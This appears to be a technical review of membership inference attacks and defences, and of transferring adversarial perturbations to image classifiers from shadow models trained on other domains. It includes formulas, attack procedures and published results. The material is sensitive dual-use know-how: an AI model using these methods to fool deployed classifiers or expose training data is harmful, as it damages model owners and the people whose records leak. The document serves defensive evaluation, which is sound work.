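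Dropout even raised the target's test accuracy on more than half of the datasets, for example from 72% to 83% on shopping records sorted into 50 classes. A defender can expect such a gain only if the original model did little to prevent overfitting. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021) point out that many models already use dropout and still leak information about which records they were trained on. Their classifiers used both dropout and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, but the best attacks on the five CIFAR-100 classifiers were still right about 82% of the time on average.

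Stronger dropout gives more protection but lowers the target model's accuracy more. When Salem and colleagues switched off 75% of the connections in both layers, the attack's precision and recall on the 100-class shopping data fell to 0.53, but the target became less accurate. Stacking reduced accuracy more than dropout did on several datasets, probably in part because each of the three models learns from only a third of the data.

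### Does the result carry over to unrelated shadow data?

Salem and colleagues justified the omission by noting that the two attackers build their shadow models in the same way and differ only in their data. This is partly convincing, because dropout changes the target's outputs. If it makes the outputs for members and non-members more alike, every attack that relies on those outputs has less information for telling the two groups apart.

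Some signal remained after dropout, and how much of it an attacker can use depends on their shadow data. An out-of-domain attacker would usually do worse than an in-domain one, though not always. Against the undefended newsgroup model, a shadow model trained on shopping records produced a better attack than one trained on newsgroup posts. Dropout failed to protect that model, and an out-of-domain attacker may have been the most dangerous one it faced, but Salem and colleagues did not test dropout against such an attacker.

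Dropout also had different effects on the two attackers that were tested. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the precision of the attack without a shadow model by more than 25% and its recall by more than 40%, but on MNIST that attack's recall rose, possibly because this attacker sets the threshold using random images, and dropout may change the target's confidence on random images more than on digits.

If an out-of-domain attacker trains a shadow model on faces with 50% dropout, it may overfit much more or much less than the target, a photograph classifier with the same dropout. The defence could therefore widen or narrow the difference in confidence between the two models, and only a test would show which.

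### Why differential privacy covers every attacker

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. It requires randomness in training, so that the same data can produce many different models. Let M(D) be the model that training produces from dataset D, and let D and D′ differ in one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

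Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

A smaller ε, known as the privacy budget, gives a stronger guarantee. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee with ε alone fails. Lomurno and Matteucci (2022), in *On the utility and protection of optimization with differential privacy*, list among its advantages that it holds regardless of what the attacker knows. The reason becomes clear when we apply the definition to membership inference:

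1. Choose a record and an attack, including the attacker's shadow data. Let S be the set of models for which this attack would call the record a member.
2. If the record was in the training data, the probability that the model falls in S is the attack's true-positive rate.
3. If the record was not in the training data, that probability is the attack's false-positive rate.
4. The definition therefore gives: true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

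The shadow data affects only which models belong to S. The inequality holds for every S, so the limit is the same whether the attacker has SVHN, MNIST or no data.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.00273, or about 0.27%. The attacker could expect to find at most 27 of 10,000 members while misclassifying 10 of 10,000 non-members as members. For comparison, LiRA found 8.4% of members at this false-positive rate on an undefended CIFAR-10 model.

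The guarantee is weaker for average measures. Applying the definition in both directions, and ignoring δ, limits the AUC to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 for ε = 1. An attack could therefore have an AUC well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a person contributed five photographs, the limit for all five is roughly ε = 5, which allows a true-positive rate of about 15% in the same example. Differential privacy also doesn't hide the kind of data that the model learned from. A good handwriting classifier has to respond differently to handwriting than to street photographs, so an attacker can still tell where a record comes from.

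Testing with non-members from another source can make a private model look exposed. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated data and an attack that labels low-loss records as members. When the non-members had a different mean from the training data, the attack looked stronger against both differentially private training and ordinary ridge regression. If an attack exceeds the theoretical limit, an evaluator should check the non-members before concluding that the training software has a bug.

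### What differentially private training costs

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each training step, it computes a separate gradient for every record, which shows how that record would change the model's weights. It shortens any gradient longer than a set maximum, adds the gradients together, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. A running calculation tracks the total ε. More noise lowers ε but makes learning harder.

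Lomurno and Matteucci trained a small convolutional network with three privacy budgets and δ = 0.00001. The second column below applies the formula above, and the others show their measurements:

| Privacy budget | Limit on members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | MNIST test accuracy | Attack AUC, CIFAR-10 | Attack AUC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | None | 66.4% | 99.2% | 0.689 | 0.738 |
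| ε = 8 | None in practice | 53.6% | 96.8% | 0.536 | 0.583 |
| ε = 4 | 5.5% | 53.8% | 96.3% | 0.545 | 0.598 |
| ε = 2 | 0.74% | 51.8% | 94.2% | 0.527 | 0.585 |

Training with differential privacy lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 to 15 percentage points. On MNIST, the network made four to seven times as many errors, although the drop in accuracy was small in percentage points. Training with ε = 2 also took 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary training. These figures date from 2022 and come from one simple network with settings tuned for ordinary training, so a defender should measure the accuracy loss and training time on their own model.

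The attack did about equally well at all three budgets, although the theoretical limit on its success varies greatly. The low AUC at ε = 8 is therefore only a test result, like those for dropout, and a stronger attack might do better. Li and colleagues likewise treat DP-SGD with little noise as a defence that needs testing, because its ε is too large for a useful guarantee.

Lomurno and Matteucci found that ordinary regularisation protected their models about as well as DP-SGD. On MNIST, dropout combined with L2 regularisation gave an attack AUC of 0.555 and a test accuracy of 99.4%, both better than any DP-SGD model achieved. This is a good reason to regularise a model, but a low average AUC does not guarantee that every record is protected.

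Their experiment may also come closest to testing a defence against an out-of-domain attacker. They describe one of their two attacks as using a single shadow model and no knowledge of the data distribution, but they don't name the shadow model's training data, and they report only the more successful attack for each target. The AUC of 0.738 for the undefended MNIST model is also surprisingly high, since other researchers found that attacks on such models did barely better than guessing.

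### Gaussian input masking

Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, studied a simpler way to add noise. At each training step, the defender multiplies every input value by a new random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of κ:

x̃ = x ⊙ c, where c follows N(1, κ²I)

The symbol ⊙ means each value in the input x has its own multiplier in c. With κ = 0.5, a pixel value of 0.8 typically becomes a value between 0.4 and 1.2. The network never trains on exactly the same image twice, which makes memorising harder. For a two-layer network, Kolomyaki and colleagues prove that the average training loss is approximately the loss of a smoothed version of the network plus a penalty that grows with κ², so masking acts as regularisation.

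The test of this defence used the in-domain attack of Salem and colleagues. CIFAR-10 images were split into four separate sets of 10,520, which served as members and non-members for the target and shadow models, so the shadow data was in-domain throughout. MNIST appears only in an unrelated experiment on distributed training, and no test used an SVHN shadow model against an MNIST target.

After 120 passes through the training data, the attack on a fully connected network gave these results:

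| Noise level κ | Attack AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 (no masking) | 0.782 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 |
| 1.2 | 0.585 |
| 1.8 | 0.543 |

The protection is substantial, but strong noise reduces accuracy. In a separate experiment with a larger fully connected network, a κ of about 0.2 slightly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a κ of 1.8 reduced it to 49.9%. Stopping training early may protect records as well as masking does. Without masking, the attack's AUC was 0.578 after 20 training passes, slightly lower than with κ = 1.2 after 120. To find out whether masking adds protection beyond early stopping, an evaluator would have to compare masked and early-stopped models of equal accuracy.

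Kolomyaki and colleagues also leave it unclear whether the attacker used masking. They say that the shadow model imitates the target's training process, which suggests that the attacker did, but they mention masking only for the protected models. An attacker who trained the shadow model without masking might have learned a threshold too high for the target, which would affect precision and recall more than AUC.

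Masking has no formal guarantee, because the analysis doesn't include a privacy budget. Kolomyaki and colleagues also compared masking with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, and found the gap between the two methods was smaller for a larger convolutional network. The comparison again used the in-domain attack, so it doesn't show how either method affects an attacker with unrelated data.

### DAMIA: training on a related dataset

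Huang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *DAMIA*, did use SVHN and MNIST together, but gave the second dataset to the defender instead of the attacker. Their defence relies on domain adaptation, which uses labelled data from one domain to learn to classify data from another. To protect MNIST, for example, the defender does the following:

1. Remove the labels from the private MNIST images.
2. Find a related dataset with the same classes, such as SVHN, and keep its labels.
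3. Train a network to classify the SVHN images while making its internal features for the two datasets as similar as possible.

In the main version of the defence, the training loss is

loss = classification error on SVHN + λ · D²

where D is the distance between the average features of the two datasets and λ sets how much this distance matters. The model never learns the labels of the private images, so training doesn't directly raise its confidence in their correct classes, which is the main source of the membership signal.

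Huang and colleagues also tested the defence on photographs of office objects from three sources: webcams, better cameras (DSLRs) and Amazon product pages. The table shows results for one of their networks:

| Private data | Labelled data | Test accuracy on private data | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 77.0% | 50.3% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 22.5% | 50.4% |
| Webcam photographs | Amazon photographs | 45.9% | 53.5% |
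| Webcam photographs | DSLR photographs | 93.1% | 52.2% |

Without the defence, the attack was right 68.0% of the time on the webcam photographs and 77.3% on the Amazon ones, so the defence removed most of a real leak in both cases. Huang and colleagues give no undefended result for MNIST, where an ordinary classifier is over 99% accurate and normally leaks very little. The defence lowers accuracy on MNIST by 22 percentage points, though there was probably little leakage to remove.

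The 77.0% is also no better than classifiers trained only on SVHN can achieve, so the defender might as well have left out the private MNIST data. Those classifiers' reported accuracy on MNIST ranges from 59% to 82.4%, and they can't leak membership in MNIST because they never trained on it.

The defence works much better when the two datasets are very similar, as with the webcam and DSLR photographs. In the most extreme test, Huang and colleagues used copies of the webcam photographs with altered brightness as the labelled data. Test accuracy was 100%, and the attack was right 51.0% of the time. But this puts slightly altered private images back into training with their labels. If the labelled data also included altered copies of the test photographs, the model would have been trained on versions of both members and non-members, and the attack would have failed for that reason. Huang and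 colleagues don't say whether they excluded those copies.

The attack used a simple confidence threshold and no shadow model, so it did not test how closely the attacker's data has to match the target's. The results also cover only the private dataset. The model learns the labels of the other dataset too, and may leak membership in it. That leak is harmless only if the other dataset is public.

### Letting the attacker copy the defence

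A defence can look effective only because the attacker's shadow model lacks it. Suppose a two-class target gives typical members a confidence of 0.99 and typical non-members 0.90, and the attacker has learned to label records above 0.95 as members. The defender rescales the outputs, which changes these values to about 0.71 and 0.61. The attacker's 0.95 threshold then labels every record a non-member and is right half the time. If the attacker rescales the shadow model's outputs in the same way, they learn a threshold of about 0.66 and the attack works again.

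*Segmentations-Leak* (2019) tested defences on models that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Adding Gaussian noise to the outputs gave little protection when the attacker added noise from the same distribution to the shadow model's outputs. Returning only the predicted classes reduced the leak only slightly when the attacker adapted to that defence too. The paper recommends DP-SGD for such models.

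Some attacks, such as the correctness rule, don't need to adapt to a defence. This rule guesses "member" whenever the target classifies a record correctly. As Li and colleagues argue, a defence that leaves a gap between training and test accuracy can't be effective against it, however well the defence works against more elaborate attacks. MemGuard, for example, slightly changes the returned posteriors to mislead an attack model but keeps the predicted class, so the correctness rule works as well as before.

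This rule can also be the stronger attack. On Li and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-100 models, its accuracy was about 81%, compared with 75% for an attack based on the three highest posteriors. A defender who tested only the posterior-based attack would have underestimated the leak.

Li and colleagues tested their defence against attackers who also used it to train their shadow models. The defence trains the model on blends of two records and penalises differences between its outputs on training records and on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the best attack's average accuracy from 82% to 63%, while the target's test accuracy stayed at about 36.5%. This is strong evidence that the defence weakens in-domain attacks, but Li and colleagues didn't test it against attackers using shadow data from another domain.

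### How to run a fair test

A test that includes an out-of-domain attacker should proceed as follows:

1. Train the target with and without the defence on the same records, and report the test accuracy of both versions. Take the non-members from the target's own distribution.
2. Attack both versions with in-domain shadow data. For the defended target, apply the defence to the shadow model as well. This is usually the harder case for the defender, because the attacker's data and training method both match the target's.
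3. Repeat the attack with several out-of-domain datasets. Against the defended target, train the shadow model both with and without the defence, because copying it may not help when the data differs.
4. Attack both versions without a shadow model, using the correctness rule and a ranking by confidence in the correct class.
5. Repeat everything with new data splits, and report the AUC and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate as well as the average accuracy.

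Testing the undefended target in every case shows how much of the protection comes from the defence. The table below gives invented attack accuracies for two defences. Defence A only rescales the target's confidence, and defence B reduces overfitting.

| Attack | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain shadow model, with the defence | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Out-of-domain shadow model, without the defence | 53% | 50% | 50% |
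| Correctness rule, no shadow model | 68% | 68% | 54% |

The out-of-domain attack was hardly better than guessing even without a defence, so an evaluator who ran only that attack on the defended targets would wrongly consider both defences perfect. The other two attacks show that defence A doesn't reduce the leak at all.

This can also happen with real data. In the CINIC-10 test in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, all the individual attacks did significantly worse with mismatched shadow data, with no defence in place. An evaluator who tested a defence only under that mismatch could credit the drop to a defence that did nothing. The apparent protection could also end once an attacker obtained a few thousand in-domain records, trained a matching shadow model and attacked the same target again.

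## Fooling a target with perturbations made on a model from another domain

An attacker can prepare an adversarial example entirely on the shadow model and show the target only the finished image. Because the perturbation has to mislead both models, a domain mismatch should weaken this attack more than one that relies on general signs of overfitting. Published fooling rates range from barely above the rate for random noise to about 99%, and the highest come from shadow models trained on the same kind of data as the target.

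### The transfer attack

The basic attack has four steps:

1. Train a shadow model f, or download one.
2. Take an image x of the kind the target classifies, with correct class y.
3. Search for the perturbation δ that raises the shadow model's loss the most without changing any pixel by more than a bound ε.
4. Submit x + δ to the target.

Step 3 is the optimisation problem

maximise J( f(x + δ), y ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

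where J is the loss. The fast gradient sign method solves it roughly in a single step. It works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Stronger attacks take many small steps. Papers usually give ε in brightness levels out of 255, and most of the attacks below use 10 or 16.

A simple calculation shows what transfer requires. Suppose the shadow model and the target each score a 784-pixel digit by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding the results, and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack lowers the shadow model's score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. The target's score falls at pixels where the two weights have the same sign and rises at the others. If the signs agree at a share p of the pixels, the target's score falls by

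3.92 × (2p − 1)

The perturbation moves the score by 3.14 at 90% agreement, 0.78 at 60% and zero at 50%. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by only about 0.14, so a perturbation made on one model can be useful against another even if the two agree on only slightly more than half of the pixels.

In a real example of high agreement from *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s learned similar weights, so they have similar adversarial examples. According to the same overview, an attacker who trains on their own data relies partly on luck, but one who trains the shadow model on the target's answers can improve the odds of fooling the target by making the shadow model a better copy of it.

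### What models from different domains share

Neural networks with different designs can share weaknesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a possible explanation, which is that the vulnerability comes from the data. Images contain "non-robust" patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change can disturb. Different networks trained on the same images would learn the same patterns, so one perturbation could fool them all.

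For this to work across domains, the datasets must share some of these patterns. The early layers of a network respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, which occur in pictures of almost anything, so these are better candidates than patterns tied to particular classes. If the shadow model recognises 1,000 kinds of object and the target recognises digits, pushing an image out of the shadow model's "tabby cat" region crosses a boundary that the target doesn't have.

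Experiments on individual layers support this explanation. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) disrupted different layers of ImageNet classifiers and tried the resulting perturbations on other tasks. With a 152-layer network, disrupting an early layer worked best against targets with broad classes such as "ship" and "truck", and disrupting a middle layer against targets that distinguish species or car models. Late layers worked best only against other ImageNet classifiers.

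Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, also found that middle layers transferred best to classes the attack had not seen in training. They suggest that earlier layers have not yet extracted enough useful information, while later ones are too specific to the shadow model's dataset and classes.

### Out-of-domain images and out-of-domain shadow models

Researchers use "cross-domain" for two situations, one much harder than the other. In the easier one, the attacker passes out-of-domain images through a shadow model trained on the target's kind of data. In the harder one, the shadow model itself comes from another domain. Naseer, Khan and colleagues tested both in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019).

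Their attack trains a generator, a network that turns any image into a perturbed version in one pass. A fixed, pretrained classifier serves as the shadow model. The generator learns from one collection of images, such as paintings, to change the classifier's outputs while keeping the perturbations within the bound. The attacker then uses the generator to perturb images of the kind the target classifies.

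The loss compares the classifier's outputs for the perturbed image x′ with those for the clean image x:

loss = cross-entropy( f(x′) − f(x), y )

The subtraction helps by giving the generator a larger gradient at the start of training, when x′ and x get the same outputs. For example, if a two-class classifier outputs 10 for the correct class and 2 for the other, before conversion to probabilities, it is so confident that the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the correct output is only about 0.0003. This gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. After subtraction, both values are zero and the gradient is 0.5. With paintings and a ResNet-152 shadow model, the subtraction raised fooling rates on four other classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points.

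The table shows selected results at a bound of 10. All targets are ImageNet classifiers, and ChexNet is a network for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays.

| Images used to train the generator | Shadow model and its training data | Target | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | VGG-16, ImageNet | The same VGG-16 | 99.6% |
| Paintings | VGG-16, ImageNet | VGG-19 | 99.0% |
| Paintings | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 47.9% |
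| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 52.6% |
| Paintings | ChexNet, chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 31.5% |
| Chest X-rays | ChexNet, chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 22.0% |
| None (random noise) | None | ResNet-50 | 18.1% |

The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. That figure comes from an easier case, in which the shadow models were trained on ImageNet, like the targets, and the target was either the shadow model itself or a closely related model. At the same bound, generators trained on medical images succeeded on only 20.5% to 40.8% of images, depending on the target.

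The domain of the practice images has little effect on the fooling rate. Against ResNet-152, replacing ImageNet photographs with paintings lowered the rate by about five percentage points, while comics gave a higher rate than the photographs, at 58.2%. The domain of the shadow model has a much larger effect. Perturbations made with paintings fooled VGG-19 on 85.9% of images when the shadow model was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, and on 47.1% when it was ChexNet. Noise fooled VGG-19 on 23.6%.

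The change of architecture could explain part of that drop, but probably not most of it. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack with an ImageNet-trained DenseNet-169, which is in the same network family as ChexNet. This version reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version with ChexNet and paintings.

The conclusion of Naseer and colleagues' paper also cites success rates of about 88% and 72% for attacks made without any knowledge of the target's data. These rates do come from ChexNet, but at a bound of 32, where random noise alone fooled the same targets on 40% to 61% of images. A fair comparison between attacks requires subtracting the noise result, which leaves an advantage of about four percentage points for chest X-rays against ResNet-50 at a bound of 10.

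### Disrupting features instead of class scores

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA), by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the generator but does not use the shadow model's class scores. It trains the generator to minimise the cosine similarity between the middle-layer features of the clean and perturbed images. This is the harder situation, because the practice images and the shadow model both come from ImageNet, while the targets come from seven other datasets.

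One variant also randomly shifts the brightness and contrast of the practice images, because these differ between datasets. For example, pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in SVHN. The table gives the targets' accuracy after the attack at a bound of 10, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack. The last column shows results for a shadow model trained on photographs of 200 bird species instead of ImageNet.

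| Target's data | No attack | Naseer and colleagues' attack | BIA | BIA with random shifts | BIA, bird shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 52.8% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 32.4% | 22.5% | 20.8% | 54.6% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 91.7% |

The ImageNet shadow model in this table is VGG-16. Attacking features worked better than attacking class scores on all four datasets, but SVHN was hard to attack either way. The best attack on SVHN used a DenseNet-169 shadow model and random shifts, and still left the target model with 81.5% accuracy. Street-view digits have little in common with ImageNet's animals and objects, and recognising them may depend less on texture.

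The bird shadow model did far worse than the ImageNet one on both CIFAR datasets. The narrow subject may explain this, but the generator also trained on only about 5,800 images instead of 1.2 million, and the test can't separate the two causes. The result does suggest that out-of-domain shadow models vary widely in quality. A model that has learned 1,000 varied classes gives the attacker features that suit many targets. As a source of shadow data, SVHN is closer to the bird dataset than to ImageNet.

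BIA did much more damage to targets that distinguish birds, cars or aircraft. With DenseNet-169 as the shadow model, their average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 29.2%, and to 20.8% with a variant that concentrates on image regions to which many features respond. These targets may have inherited features from the same source as the shadow model, since classifiers for specialised tasks often start from ImageNet weights and then train further on their own data. The same could be true of ChexNet.

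Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CDTA*, ruled this out by training all their targets from scratch, on comic-book pages, flowers, birds and food. Their shadow model is a network trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. It learns to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, so it never specialises in any set of classes. The attack then works on each image separately and maximises

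Σ ‖h_l(x + δ) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖ − cos( h(x), h(x + δ) )

where h_l(x) is the output of layer l and h(x) is the final output. The first term adds up how far the features move at three intermediate layers and the output, relative to their original size. The second rewards a final output that points in a different direction from the original.

At a bound of 16, the average success rates over four targets per dataset were:

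| Target's data | Ordinary ImageNet classifier | Standard training without labels | CDTA | Naseer and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | 67% | 26% | 84% | 74% |
| Flowers | 11% | 7% | 28% | 21% |
| Birds | 65% | 18% | 82% | 57% |
| Food | 79% | 41% | 94% | 89% |

The first three columns of results use different shadow models for the new attack. The model trained without labels in the standard way did much worse than an ordinary classifier. Results improved when the researchers removed greyscale conversion and similar colour changes from the training and filtered out fine detail. They believe these two changes balanced the network's reliance on shape and texture.

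These are the strongest results for a shadow model with different training data from the target's, but every attack failed against the flower targets. Li, Wu and colleagues don't explain why. They also don't report the targets' accuracy on clean images, so some of the successes on the other datasets may be images the target would have misclassified anyway. ImageNet also contains many pictures of birds and food, so the attacker had photographs of similar things, despite lacking the target's data and classes.

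### Forcing a particular wrong answer

All the attacks described so far succeed if the target gives any wrong answer. Many attackers need a specific wrong answer, such as making a car classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. When the shadow and target models have no classes in common, the shadow model has no output for the answer the attacker wants.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, solved this with stand-in classes. The attacker first sends ordinary images from the shadow model's dataset to the target and records the predicted labels. If the target labels many lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker then perturbs an image until the shadow model classifies it as a lizard, hoping that the target will label it a snake. The preparation needs only predicted labels and a limited number of queries. Inkawhich and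 colleagues found that these correspondences between classes barely changed across target architectures and were mostly intuitive, so an attacker might guess them without any queries.

They compared an attack on the shadow model's class scores with one on its features. The feature attack trains small helper models to recognise the stand-in class from intermediate layers, then raises their confidence while moving the features away from those of the original image. The bound was 16. In two tests, the shadow models and targets had learned 15 different groups of ImageNet classes each. In a third, ImageNet shadow models attacked classifiers for Places365, a collection of scenes. The averages below cover the pairs of classes that looked most promising:

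| Test | Pairs of classes | Any wrong answer: class scores | Any wrong answer: features | Chosen answer: class scores | Chosen answer: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, related subjects | 11 | 27% | 63% | 7% | 33% |
| ImageNet groups, less related | 10 | 27% | 54% | 5% | 21% |
| ImageNet to Places365 | 20 | 58% | 86% | 3% | 33% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages. Using "small vehicle" as a stand-in for "large vehicle" worked on 65% of images, but using "boat" worked on 2%, although the target had labelled many boats as large vehicles. Eight of the 20 Places365 pairs were the same class in both datasets, such as "carousel". The target gave the chosen answer on 44% of images for those pairs and on 26% for the other twelve. Success also depended on the starting image. The target labelled 84% of the perturbed monkey pictures as "snakes", compared with 32%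 of the clothing pictures.

All the images in the first two tests came from ImageNet, so the classes differed but the style of photograph did not. The results therefore show that an attacker can succeed without shared classes, but not that perturbations made on an SVHN model could cause a handwriting model to make an error the attacker chose.

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that most other work on this problem has made the attack too easy. Earlier methods trained their generators on out-of-domain images but computed the loss on a classifier trained on the supposedly unknown dataset. Some also used that dataset's labels or images directly. Gonçalves and colleagues call this data leakage and cite Naseer and colleagues' method as an example. The criticism applies to the 99% result, although Naseer and colleagues labelled that setting separately from the ChexNet one. It doesn't apply to the stand-in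 method, whose shadow models never trained on the target's data.

The paper's own attack, CD-MTA, uses neither the target's data nor its classes in training. The attacker chooses the label the target should give by supplying one example image of that class. A generator then perturbs the original image so that its middle-layer features resemble those of the example. The generator and the shadow model are both trained on ImageNet, and the perturbation bound is 16. The next table, for a ResNet-50 shadow model, compares CD-MTA with CGNC, an earlier method that describes the chosen class in words. The second column shows the score that would result if the target gave every perturbed image the same label.

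| Target's data | One fixed answer | CGNC | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| SVHN | 10% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 200 bird species | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10.7% |
| 100 aircraft models | 1% | 1.7% | 21.1% |

The bird and aircraft figures are for the most vulnerable of three target architectures. Without leakage, an attacker can sometimes force a chosen answer but usually fails. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the attack did little or no better than a fixed answer would. These rates average over all classes, while Inkawhich and colleagues selected pairs that looked promising, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

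### Attacking a digit classifier

No published study appears to report how well perturbations made on an SVHN model transfer to an MNIST target. The closest result is in *Siamese networks for generating adversarial examples* (2018). The attacker sent 5,000 photographs of everyday objects to an MNIST classifier and used the labels it returned to learn a single perturbation for all digits. With its size bounded at 0.3, this perturbation fooled the classifier on 36.5% of the MNIST test images, more than random perturbations did. The paper compares this with 78.7% for an earlier attack whose queries resembled the target's data.

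That attacker learned from the target's outputs, so an attacker with only an SVHN model would probably do worse at the same bound. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, the bound of 0.3 is about 76 brightness levels out of 255, much larger than the 10 or 16 in the photograph experiments. Attackers can use larger perturbations on digits because a handwritten 4 stays legible under heavy noise.

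The missing test is fairly easy to run. The main technical problem is that an SVHN model expects a 32×32 colour image. The evaluator should therefore treat the conversion from greyscale as the first step of the shadow model and compute the gradient for the original 784 pixels. Each grey pixel's gradient is then the sum of its gradients in the three colour channels. If the evaluator perturbs the colour image and then converts it back, changes in different channels can cancel out, and the attack will look weaker than it is.

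The shadow model will also misclassify many clean digits. Raising the loss on those digits gives the attacker little guidance, which is another reason to try a feature attack. The evaluator should report results at several perturbation bounds, alongside the usual controls of random noise and an in-domain shadow model.

### Small mismatches and several shadow models

The 2026 review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* distinguishes transfer between architectures, datasets and domains. It considers transfer between domains the hardest because both the task and the meaning of the images change. But a mismatch in the data can weaken the attack even when the task stays the same.

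Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tried to fool commercial services and realised they did not know what data to train a shadow model on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they then built a test that varies the source of the dataset, the model architecture and the balance between classes. Each property can either match the target's or differ from it, which gives eight cases. All three match in C1, only the dataset source differs in C5, and none match in C8.

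The test has three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of images through Google and another through Bing, removed unsuitable pictures by hand, and kept 10,000 per set. They trained three architectures at four levels of class balance and ran about 13,000 tests. Mismatches in all three properties (image source, architecture and class balance) noticeably weakened the attacks, even though Google's and Bing's pictures of cats and dogs are about as similar as separately collected datasets can be. A different class balance could greatly weaken an attack, and images of the rarer class were easier to attack. Simple image alterations were also effective, so an evaluator should compare a transfer attack with these alterations as well as with noise.

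The choice of target can affect a perturbation's success more than the domain mismatch does. *LymphNode* (2026) optimised a perturbation on CIFAR-10 and applied it to models for other datasets. At the lowest sparsity setting, the perturbation opened an accuracy gap of 40.8 percentage points on a CIFAR-100 model but only 19.3 on CIFAR-10 itself. The paper attributes the larger gap to the fragility of a model that has to separate 100 similar classes. The perturbation performed less well on STL-10, whose images have a different resolution. A high fooling rate on an out-of-domain target may therefore be due more to the target than to the attack.

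A low success rate with one shadow model is equally easy to misread. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that perturbations from a single shadow model fooled other detectors 7.2% of the time on average. When it counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation from any shadow model worked, the average for the same attack rose to 91.9%. Using two attacks raised it to 96.4%, and even the most resistant detector failed on 63.1% of images.

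An attacker without feedback from the target can't know which version will work, so these numbers are upper limits, but one who can submit several versions of an image and see whether each gets through can come closer to them. Evaluators should report both the average over shadow models and the share of images for which at least one shadow model's perturbation fools the target. Using several models to make each perturbation also strengthens the attack. When Zhang and colleagues trained the BIA generator with random shifts against four ImageNet networks instead of VGG-16 alone, accuracy on SVHN fell from 88.0% to 81.7%.

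### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training is the most common defence. The defender perturbs training images to raise the model's loss and trains the model to classify them correctly. How well this works against transferred attacks depends on how the defender makes the perturbations.

Naseer and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers that had been defended by training on perturbations made with other models. They trained their generator on paintings, using an Inception-v3 shadow model trained on ImageNet and a perturbation bound of 16. The attack succeeded on about 99% of images against ordinary classifiers and on 65% to 75% against the defended ones. Slightly blurring the perturbation raised the success rate against the defended classifiers to between 76% and 85%. On a larger set of images, the blurred perturbation increased the defended classifiers' error rates by 43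 to 48 percentage points, a smaller but still serious failure.

Longer training made the generator better at fooling ordinary classifiers but worse at fooling defended ones. Naseer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model rely on different features. An evaluator who tunes an attack on an undefended model and then applies it unchanged to a defended one may therefore overestimate the defence.

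Gonçalves and colleagues obtained much better results for the defender when they attacked ResNet-50 models whose adversarial training limited either the total size of the perturbation or the change to each pixel. With a DenseNet-121 shadow model, CD-MTA produced the chosen answer as follows:

| Target | Chosen answer produced |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.1% |
| Trained on images with altered textures | 21.9% |
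| Adversarially trained, total size limited | 13.7% |
| Adversarially trained, change per pixel limited | 0.6% |

The attack limits the change per pixel too, which may explain why the last defence did best. An attempt that fails to produce the chosen answer can still produce another wrong one, so 0.6% doesn't mean the target classified the remaining images correctly.

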